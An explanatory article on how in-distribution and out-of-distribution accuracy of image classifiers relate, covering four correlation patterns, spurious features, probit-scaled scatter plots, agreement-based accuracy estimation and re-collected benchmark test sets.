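# Positive transfer, underspecification, misspecification and no transfer: reading how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy vary together

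## The two accuracies and the four patterns

Positive transfer, underspecification, misspecification and no transfer are four ways in which the accuracy of machine-learning models on familiar data can relate to their accuracy on unfamiliar data. The scheme comes from Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, who combined the findings of an earlier and much larger study with their own results. Developers usually have to choose between trained models before they have seen much of the data on which the chosen model will run, and accuracy on familiar data is often the only score they have. How far they can rely on that score depends on which pattern holds. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

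### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Developers normally train a classifier on part of a correctly labeled dataset and hold back the rest, so both parts come from the same source. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of the held-back inputs that the model labels correctly. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which a source yields each combination of input and label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct labels on data for the same task from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year, or sketches where the training data were photographs. The classes stay the same. OOD detection is a different problem, in which the goal is to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

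A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. The lighting may change, or the mix of classes, or the objects and backgrounds that usually appear with a class. Teney and colleagues consider only covariate shifts, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a picture of a cow on a beach should still be labeled "cow", even if beaches are rare in the training data.

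Even a modest change of source can lower accuracy a lot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the field to count animals. They chose twenty sites in the American Southwest, trained a network on images from ten of them, and tested it on images from those ten (taken on different days) and from nine others. The region and the species were the same. The network mislabelled 19% of images from the familiar sites and 41% from the new ones, so ID accuracy was 81% and OOD accuracy was 59%. The mix of species was similar at the two sets of sites, so it probably does not explain the drop in accuracy. Cropping each image to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

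### Robust and spurious features

Beery and colleagues opened their paper with three photographs of cows and the labels a commercial image-labelling service gave them. The service recognised the cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included terms like water and seashore, but not cow.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, used the cow example in a thought experiment that much of the later literature repeats. Suppose that most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. A network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on a cow standing on sand. The animal's shape is a robust feature (many papers call it "invariant"), a property of the input whose relation to the label is the same in the ID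 and OOD data. The landscape is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the ID data but is useless or misleading in the OOD data.

Definitions of "spurious" differ slightly. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past, so instability alone is enough. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a correlation as spurious only if it improves ID performance and harms OOD performance. A background that becomes a little less reliable on new data but remains a good clue is spurious under the first definition but not the second. Under both, a feature is spurious only relative to a pair of data sources; grass, for example, remains an excellent clue to cows as long as the photos are taken in pastures.

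In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how heavily current models rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes, ranked from closely related to remote. All 35 models lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairings. When the object was painted out and only the background remained, six representative models still chose the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for blind guessing among a thousand classes. When objects were placed on a blank or noisy background, the models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The background therefore helps on ordinary images, which is why models come to use it. For a minority of backgrounds,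 more often human environments than nature scenes, accuracy instead rose as the object became more out of place.

Ordinary training has no means of telling the two kinds of feature apart. Its standard form is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer, and training adjusts the model f so as to make the average penalty over the n training examples as small as possible:

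minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. Any feature that lowers the average is welcome, whatever its prospects elsewhere.

Arjovsky and colleagues show the consequence in a small linear example. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The target is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ². A by-product of the target is X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is, so X₁ is robust. Regressing Y on both gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, these are 0.09 and 0.91; with σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. ERM puts nearly all the weight on X₂ because X₂ predicts Y more precisely in the training data. If X₂ is changed in a new environment (the paper's example sets it to a million), the fitted rule gives absurd predictions, while the rule that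 uses X₁ alone is unaffected.

### From one gap to a scatter plot

The difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy measures how much accuracy it loses OOD, but does not show whether a model with better ID accuracy would also do better OOD. To find out, researchers train many models on the same dataset, varying the network design, random seed, length of training or training method. They plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The points usually lie below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Their distance from the diagonal does not determine the direction of the trend, so a set of models may all lose thirty percentage points OOD and still form a neat rising line.

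Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, drew such plots on a larger scale than earlier studies. They took networks of nine architectures (layouts of a network's layers), all pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them, that is, continued their training on a smaller dataset. This produced more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. The runs differed in learning rate, number of passes through the data, whether the training images were randomly altered, whether training changed the whole network or only its last layer, and whether it used the full dataset or only 100 or 10 examples per class. The 36 datasets fell into ten tasks. In most of the tasks, they trained on each dataset in turn and tested on all the others with the same classes; four tasks came with fixed ID and OOD test sets. This gave 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD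 dataset, each with its own scatter plot. The plots include only the runs that trained the whole network on the full dataset.

They saw four shapes. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy, as when networks trained on clip art were tested on sketches in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in six visual styles. In others, the points formed a vertical line because networks with nearly identical ID accuracies, often close to 100%, had widely different OOD accuracies. Their example is training on sketches and testing on photographs in PACS, another multi-style collection. The points formed a low horizontal line when networks trained on DomainNet's infographics were tested on its quick doodles, because ID accuracy varied widely while OOD accuracy was always very low. Other plots showed no clear trend, such as one for two camera sites from the data of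 Beery and colleagues.

The shape of the plot varied largely by task. Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, gave rising lines for every pair, and DomainNet did for almost every pair. The camera-trap sites gave only flat lines and clouds, and PACS gave a mixture of rising and vertical lines. It is hard to say how common each shape is in general, because the tasks contributed very unequal numbers of pairs. Computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models made up 90 of the 172 pairs, and nearly all of those gave vertical lines.

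Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling line in any of the 172 plots. They therefore advise that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy for maximising OOD accuracy, even though the two rise together only on some datasets. This advice depends heavily on the absence of falling lines, because on a falling plot the model with the highest ID accuracy is the one with the lowest OOD accuracy. On a vertical or flat plot, picking the model with the highest ID accuracy may be pointless but does no systematic harm.

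### The four patterns

Teney and colleagues added the falling line, showing that it is possible in theory and that it occurs in experiments on several real datasets. They grouped the vertical line and the cloud under underspecification, an existing term for when many different models satisfy the training objective about equally well but behave differently on new data. On their account, the cloud differs only in being wider along the ID axis, for instance because the task is hard and training often stops at a mediocre solution. They extended the older term to call the falling line misspecification, because the ERM objective favours the wrong features instead of just leaving the choice open. They ordered the four patterns by the size of the shift with which each is likely to occur, from mild at the top of the table below to severe, or perhaps too severe, at the bottom.

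| Pattern | Shape of the points | Example (ID → OOD) | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive transfer | Rising line | ImageNet → ImageNet v2, a later replication of it | Improve ID accuracy |
| Underspecification | Vertical line or cloud | PACS: sketches → photographs | Inductive biases suited to the task; data augmentation suited to the task; training data from several sources |
| Misspecification | Falling line | WILDS-Camelyon17: tissue images from some hospitals → another hospital | The same as for underspecification |
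| No transfer | Low horizontal line | DomainNet: infographics → quick drawings | Open question |

An inductive bias is a preference, built into the architecture or the training method, for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated images when orientation doesn't affect the label. The remedies in the two middle rows all add information about the task that the average loss on one pool of data does not contain.

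The order is based on the idea that a larger shift makes more features spurious. When few features are spurious, whatever improves ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. With more spurious features, this correlation weakens and may become negative, and when nearly every useful feature is spurious, little is left to transfer. Teney and colleagues call the ordering "rather informal", and later evidence casts doubt on whether the size of the shift alone determines the pattern. The example column also needs some care, because Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line on Camelyon17, where Teney's group found a falling one with a different selection of models.

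### The patterns from two cues

A made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from any study, produces all four patterns from one mechanism. The task is to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. Two cues are available. The animal's shape points to the right answer on 75% of images in both distributions, since some animals are far away or half hidden. The background points to the right answer on 90% of ID images. A model goes by the background on a share w of the images and by the shape on the rest, and which images it treats in which way has nothing to do with which cue happens to be right on them. Its accuracy on any dataset is then a weighted average:

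accuracy = (1 − w) × (reliability of shape) + w × (reliability of background)

ID accuracy is 75% at w = 0, 82.5% at w = 0.5 and 90% at w = 1. OOD accuracy depends on how reliable the cues are OOD. The table shows three models in each of four situations, with reliabilities listed ID first, then OOD.

| Shape right on | Background right on | ID accuracy at w = 0, 0.5, 1 | OOD accuracy at w = 0, 0.5, 1 | Line |
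|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75% | 90%, 85% | 75, 82.5, 90 | 75, 80, 85 | Rising |
| 75%, 75% | 75%, 50% | 75, 75, 75 | 75, 62.5, 50 | Vertical |
| 75%, 75% | 90%, 10% | 75, 82.5, 90 | 75, 42.5, 10 | Falling |
| 75%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 75, 82.5, 90 | 50, 50, 50 | Flat, at chance |

Unless the line is vertical, its slope is the OOD advantage of background over shape divided by the ID advantage of background over shape. In the first row the slope is 10/15, so a one-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a gain of two thirds of a point in OOD accuracy. In the third row it is −65/15, so the same ID gain comes with a loss of more than four points in OOD accuracy.

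The sign of the slope depends on whether the background or shape predicts the label better on OOD images. The line can therefore fall even when the background still beats chance. If the background is right on 60% of OOD images and shape on 75%, OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5% to 60% as models rely more on the background. The line still rises if the background's accuracy drops from 90% in distribution to anything above 75% OOD. A model that relies only on the background is then the best available model on both datasets.

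ERM pushes w towards 1 when the background is the better cue on the ID data. That value gives the best OOD accuracy in the first row and the worst in the third. In the second row the two cues tie on the training data, so every value of w gives the same ID accuracy, and the value ERM learns depends on chance factors such as the random seed or on a built-in bias of the network. Because the tie is a property of the ID data, whether the line is vertical or falling can depend on the training set as well as on how far the OOD data have moved.

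Real plots are harder to read because models differ in more than their use of one background cue. Suppose some networks recognize shapes better, with 80% accuracy instead of 75% in both distributions. In the falling case with w = 0.5, that raises ID accuracy from 82.5% to 85% and OOD accuracy from 42.5% to 45%. A real plot therefore combines a rising trend from differences in skill at the robust cue with a falling trend from differences in reliance on the background.

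ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, is built on the same plan, with colour as the spurious cue. Colour correlates strongly with the label in two of the three domains, called +90% and +80%, and the correlation is reversed in the third, −90%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms keep high accuracy in the first two domains and do poorly in the reversed one. Adding a fourth domain brought the worst-case accuracy much closer to the median when colour was also reversed in that domain, but not when colour kept its usual relation to the label.

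### Three meanings of "misspecification"

"Misspecification" has two other established uses in this area, and confusing the meanings can reverse a conclusion. Teney and colleagues use it to mean that the training objective is wrong. ERM rewards ID accuracy, but the developer wants OOD accuracy, and the models with the highest ID accuracy are not the ones with the highest OOD accuracy.

Statisticians have long used "misspecification" to mean a wrong model class, such as a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, where no slope and intercept can reproduce the process that generated the data. *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, an online reading list, includes Peter Huber's 1967 paper on maximum-likelihood estimates under nonstandard conditions among its historical items. A model class can be right in this sense while the objective is wrong in Teney's sense. In the regression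 example of Arjovsky and colleagues, a linear model in X₁ and X₂ is the correct form for the data from either training environment. The model fails in other environments because it fits the training data so well, and a more flexible model would not fix this.

The newest use applies to benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks meant to test whether models rely on spurious correlations fail to do so, because the correlations do not change between training and test data in a way that hurts models that rely on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after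 the diagnosis. A model can learn to look for the tube. If the test images also come from treated patients, the model will score highly and still miss the untreated patients for whom a diagnosis matters most.

Salaudeen and colleagues treat a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, which earlier researchers named "accuracy on the line", as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified. In Teney's sense, "misspecified" describes a training objective, and the sign is a negative correlation. A dataset on which ordinary training is misspecified in Teney's sense is close to what Salaudeen's group wants in a benchmark.

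## Making the plot: models, test data and axes

The two studies of the Camelyon17 tissue images used different selections of models and found different patterns, so the pattern can depend on which models are plotted.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 3,000 trained models in all to draw such plots. For each pair of datasets where it reports a clear rising line, it plots between 39 and 1,060 models.

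### Which models to train

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it meets the training examples. Repeating a run with new seeds is the most direct test for underspecification, because the method stays the same. The stage of training that the seed affects also matters. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. The original seed changed OOD accuracy far more than the seed used for the last layer. However, new seeds usually give similar ID accuracies, so it is hard to tell the direction of a trend from them alone.

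Saving the network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) takes little extra effort and usually gives a wider range of ID accuracies. Miller and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a later replication, CIFAR-10.2, as the OOD data. The points moved along one rising line throughout training. But in Teney and colleagues' experiments on Camelyon17, OOD accuracy often fell over the later epochs of a run while ID accuracy rose slowly. An experimenter who saves only the final network cannot tell whether OOD accuracy peaked earlier.

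Varying settings such as the learning rate, regularisation strength and network size, or training on less data, also helps to spread models along the ID axis. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, all of these changes kept models on the same line, even with only 1% of the training data. Such changes may do little to produce models that solve the task differently.

Varying the architecture may not produce such models. Teney and colleagues warn that different architectures often share the same biases, partly because they are trained with the same algorithm. The models in a plot of fifty architectures can therefore be less varied than they seem. Data augmentation can change OOD accuracy more selectively if it alters the property that differs between the two sources. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly reduced the spread in OOD accuracy but did not eliminate it.

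Changing the training method can produce models that ERM rarely finds. Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of a final layer side by side and added a penalty when the copies responded to the same features. The resulting models covered a much wider range of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They show which combinations of the two accuracies are possible with those features, but not which ones ordinary training is likely to produce, so they need their own colour on the plot. Pretrained models also need their own colour, because Miller and colleagues found that on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

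The plot should also include models with mediocre ID accuracy. Researchers often tune every method for the highest ID accuracy and discard the rest, so the plot covers only a narrow range of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious correlations, whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods they tested had reached 98–99% ID accuracy, so a rising or falling trend could hardly have shown up.

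### Which data to test on

The ID test set must not overlap the training examples, which is hard to guarantee for models trained on much of the internet. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) concludes that an evaluator can only measure a model's accuracy from its answers to test examples it may have seen in training if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of the distribution. A transit agency's chatbot may meet this condition, since many passengers ask the same few questions. Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so a photo classifier generally needs fresh test images.

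Contamination can also change the shape of a plot, because it can help some models more than others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes language models of 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. For any number of copies, the larger models gained more. If only one of the two test sets has leaked into the training data, a difference in model size can look like a difference in how well accuracy transfers.

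The OOD data raise a similar problem, because a network may have seen them, or similar data, in pretraining. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in networks pretrained on ImageNet with its labels. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning makes more use of the new training data, so we would normally expect it to be more accurate. On Office-Home, however, linear probing had the higher average OOD accuracy, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, both methods reached about 97% when the test images were photographs. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing reached 46% and fine-tuning 77%.

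Yu and Zhang's group conclude that much of the accuracy on photograph-like test sets comes from ImageNet rather than from the training data whose transfer the test is meant to measure. The evidence is indirect, since fine-tuning can also do worse than linear probing by damaging good general features, but the link with similarity to ImageNet supports their conclusion. They recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without class labels. With one such set of weights, fine-tuning again beat linear probing on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%. They also recommend testing each model on several OOD datasets, because it is easier to tune a model to one test set than to many.

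Pretraining on images from the web makes the problem worse. CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, has probably seen sketches, paintings and cartoons of most everyday objects. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises OOD tests of these models. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan (2024) filtered LAION, a huge public collection of web images, into one training set of natural photographs and another of drawings and other renditions. A model trained on only one of these sets can then be tested on a style that is new to it. The paper concludes that the old difficulties with OOD data remain and that web-scale training gives only an "illusion" of having overcome them. Because of leakage, a test set used in a scatter plot can be OOD for one model and partly ID for another.

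### The probit scale

Most of these plots rescale accuracy instead of showing plain percentages. Miller and colleagues put both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 55% becomes 0.13, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Going from 90% to 95% therefore moves a point by about 0.36, nearly three times as far as going from 50% to 55%. This fits the intuition that halving a good classifier's errors is a bigger step than getting slightly better than a coin toss.

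A simple model of the data explains why the scale straightens trends. Suppose that two equally common classes form round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

so its probit is a ratio of signal to noise. If the OOD data multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, they multiply every classifier's probit by α/γ. All linear classifiers then lie on one straight line through the origin, whatever their weights. The table shows the line for α/γ = 0.7.

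| ID accuracy | ID probit | OOD probit | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57.0% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% |

When the axes show plain percentages, the same points form a curve. For each extra percentage point of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy rises by about 0.8 percentage points when ID accuracy is between 60% and 80%, and by 1.8 when it is between 95% and 99%.

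Miller and colleagues prove that the line still holds approximately if the class centres also move in a random direction. In d dimensions, the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier. The proof assumes that the classifiers are independent of that direction. This assumption fails if the models were pretrained on data that contain information about the shift, and such models can lie above the line.

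The probit scale is least reliable near its ends, where 0% and 100% become minus and plus infinity. On a test set of 1,000 images, five errors give a probit of 2.58 and two errors give 2.88, so three images move a point almost as far as the whole step from 90% to 95%. Near the bottom, a rise from 1% to 2% moves a point by 0.27, so a set of models that all fail OOD can appear to have a trend. Plotting the plain percentages as well guards against misreading either end. The probit never changes the order of two models, so it cannot by itself turn a steadily rising trend into a falling one.

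### Correlation within runs and across them

Pearson's correlation r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation ρ measures how similarly the two accuracies rank the models. Many papers report only R², which for a straight-line fit is the square of r and so doesn't show whether the relation rises or falls. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, shows that R² alone can be misleading. In one of its plots, R² was 0.88 although the relation was negative (ρ = −0.91). In another, a few very poor models raised R² to 0.91 while ρ was only 0.48. These plots compare predicted scores with true accuracies, but the arithmetic is the same for ID and OOD accuracy.

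The slope is worth reporting too, because a correlation near 1 can occur with large or tiny OOD gains. When the plot is nearly vertical, neither the slope nor the correlation means much, and the range of OOD accuracies among models with similar ID accuracy is more informative.

Each point also needs a confidence interval. At 90% accuracy, a 95% interval extends about 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 test images and about 0.6 with 10,000. If all the models are within one percentage point of each other on a small ID test set, their order along that axis is mostly noise. Miller and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution and remain valid near 0% and 100%. Such intervals assume that test examples are independent. Camelyon17's roughly 85,000 OOD test images are small patches of tissue from a single hospital, and many resemble each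 other, so the real uncertainty is larger than an interval based on that count would indicate.

A single correlation over all the points can also have the wrong sign for the decision being made. In this invented example, an experimenter trains three networks and saves each after three epochs.

| Network | ID accuracy by epoch | OOD accuracy by epoch | r within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 81, 82 | 62, 61, 60 | −1 |
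| B | 85, 86, 87 | 67, 66, 65 | −1 |
| C | 90, 91, 92 | 72, 71, 70 | −1 |

Within every run, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Across all nine points, r is +0.92 and ρ is +0.80, and with only the last epoch of each run, r is exactly +1. Both signs are correct, because the first comparison is within runs and the others are across them. Choosing the point with the highest ID accuracy therefore selects the best network, C, but at the epoch where its OOD accuracy is lowest. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can also arise when researchers pool different kinds of test examples.

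The remedy is to report both the within-run and the across-run correlation. The within-run correlation is r computed after subtracting each run's average from its own points, and the across-run correlation is r computed on the averages. Epochs of one run resemble each other, so the nine points above provide much less evidence than nine separate networks would. A confidence interval for r should therefore be computed by resampling whole runs.

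### Estimating the line without OOD labels

Everything so far requires correct labels for the OOD data, and labelling is often expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use unlabelled OOD data, which are usually much easier to get. It measures the agreement of two models, which is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. When the ID and OOD accuracies of neural networks lay on a rising probit line, the ID and OOD agreements of pairs of networks lay on almost the same line. When the accuracies formed no clear line, neither did the agreements.

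The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Run every model on labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data.
2. For each pair of models, compute the agreement on each dataset and convert both figures to probits.
3. Fit a straight line to the pairs, with slope a and intercept b. If the fit is poor, stop.
4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.64, which gives an estimated OOD probit of 1.15, or 87.6% accuracy. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.768 and intercept −0.287, gives 83.6%, so the estimate is four points too high. Among the datasets where the method should work, it did worst on CIFAR-10.2.

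The second method, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the OOD data. For a pair of models, it estimates the average of their OOD accuracy probits as

OOD agreement + a × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)

with every term in probits. Each pair gives one equation, and with three or more models a least-squares fit yields an estimate for each. On eight datasets with a clear line, the average error was 3.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10.2 and between 0.3 and 2.1 for the other seven. It rose to about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the line was weak. The models can even be checkpoints from one training run, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a replication of ImageNet.

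Lightly fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model need more care, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy and agreement lines matched reliably only when each copy started with a different random last layer. Shuffling the training data or using different subsets left OOD agreement too high, which makes the accuracy estimates too optimistic. On CIFAR-10-C, a digitally corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers and 37% with shuffled data.

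It was unclear why agreement should follow accuracy, since two models can agree on a wrong answer. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) explains this for linear classifiers in the bell-curve setting described above. The agreement of two such classifiers depends only on their accuracies and on a similarity score, which is 1 when they always give the same answer and about 0 when their weights are unrelated. If the shift only rescales the signal or noise, accuracy lies on the line for any linear classifiers, but agreement does so only if the similarity falls within a band that narrows as the shift grows. By the paper's fitted formula, the band for two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy runs from 0.01 to 0.67 if the shift lowers their accuracy to 85%, but only from 0.14 to 0.28 if it lowers their accuracy to 70%.

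Training from random starting weights tends to put pairs inside the band under three conditions. The best possible classifier must be very accurate on the ID data, so that a 90% classifier can still keep much of its random start. The shift must not be too large. The variation in the data must be spread over many directions, because otherwise the similarities of random pairs vary too widely. This last condition helps explain some real failures. With linear classifiers on CLIP features, agreement showed a noticeably weaker linear trend than accuracy on six of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and those six had variation concentrated in fewer directions. For Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy but 0.78 for agreement.

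In these six cases the check is too pessimistic. A more dangerous error would be for agreement to follow a line when accuracy does not. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter argue that this cannot happen in their setting, by proving that a large departure from the accuracy line causes a comparably large departure in agreement. But their bound covers only one of the three terms that make up the departure in agreement, and the other two could partly cancel that one.

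The agreement method is most likely to mislead when the line slopes downward. Two models that classify cows and camels entirely by background give identical answers everywhere, so their agreement is 100% on both datasets even if their accuracy drops from 90% to 10%. *ODP-Bench* used agreement to rank models on 29 OOD datasets. The rank correlation with true OOD accuracy was above 0.7 on 20 of them and reached 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C. But it was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the OOD test consisted of ill female patients. On those two datasets, choosing the model with the best score would have tended to select a poor one. Labelling a hundred randomly chosen OOD images protects against the worst of these errors, because that is enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

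## Positive transfer: when better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy

When the points form a rising line, a developer can choose between models by ID accuracy alone, and needs OOD labels only to learn how much accuracy will drop. Some of the clearest lines come from attempts to recreate a well-known test set.

### Two re-collected test sets

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years, so some of the progress might have come from adapting to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They tested existing models, from methods older than deep networks to the best networks of 2018, on both the old and new images.

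Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. In plain percentages, the points lay close to two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

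ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. If adaptation to the old images had accounted for more of the later models' scores, their gains should have shrunk on the new images, giving a slope below 1. Adaptation could still have caused the same drop in accuracy for every model, which would not change the slope.

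The steepness is partly an effect of the percentage scale. Converted to probits, the accuracies in the paper's main table give slopes close to 1 on both datasets. Models that improve by the same number of probits on two test sets gain more percentage points on the harder one. Other shifts, such as the one to CIFAR-10.2, give flatter lines.

The line's height depends heavily on how hard the new images are. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how often the paid online workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. In the version closest to the original, workers had picked the average photograph 73% of the time, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When the average was 85%, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and when it was 93%, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, which puts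 the line slightly above the diagonal. A straight line fitted well in all three cases.

A simple model of difficulty explains both the line and its height. Suppose that each image has a difficulty t, drawn from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and that a classifier with skill k labels the image correctly with probability Φ(k − t). Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ( (k − m) / √(s² + 1) )

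On either dataset, the probit of accuracy is a linear function of k, so the two probits are also linear functions of each other. With subscript 1 for the old images and 2 for the new ones, the slope is √(s₁² + 1) / √(s₂² + 1) and the intercept is (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₂² + 1). Making the new images harder lowers the line, and widening their spread of difficulty flattens it. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), modeled images as either easy or hard, which gives a line in plain percentages. Both models are meant as illustrations, and the later one assumes that a single number captures everything that distinguishes one classifier from another.

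### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues looked for the same line under other kinds of shift. The table shows some of their results, with the R² of a straight-line fit on probit axes.

| ID → OOD data | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | Re-collected images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | Images from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10-C | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
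| ImageNet → ImageNet v2 | Re-collected images | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | Background textures in rendered scenes | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The line also holds outside classification, on the YCB-Objects task of estimating an object's position and orientation. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods followed the same line as neural networks. The fit is weakest for iWildCam models trained from scratch, where the line accounts for only about half of the variation. Measurement error probably contributes, since the iWildCam score gives every species equal weight and many species have ten or fewer test images.

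Models that people actually train tend to fall on the line, but it is easy to build one that doesn't. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier on the CIFAR-10.2 line with 95% ID accuracy has 83.6% OOD accuracy. If it answers at random on half of the images, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 46.8%. The line predicts only 40.6% OOD accuracy at 52.5% ID accuracy, so the modified classifier is six points above the line even though it is worse than the original on both datasets.

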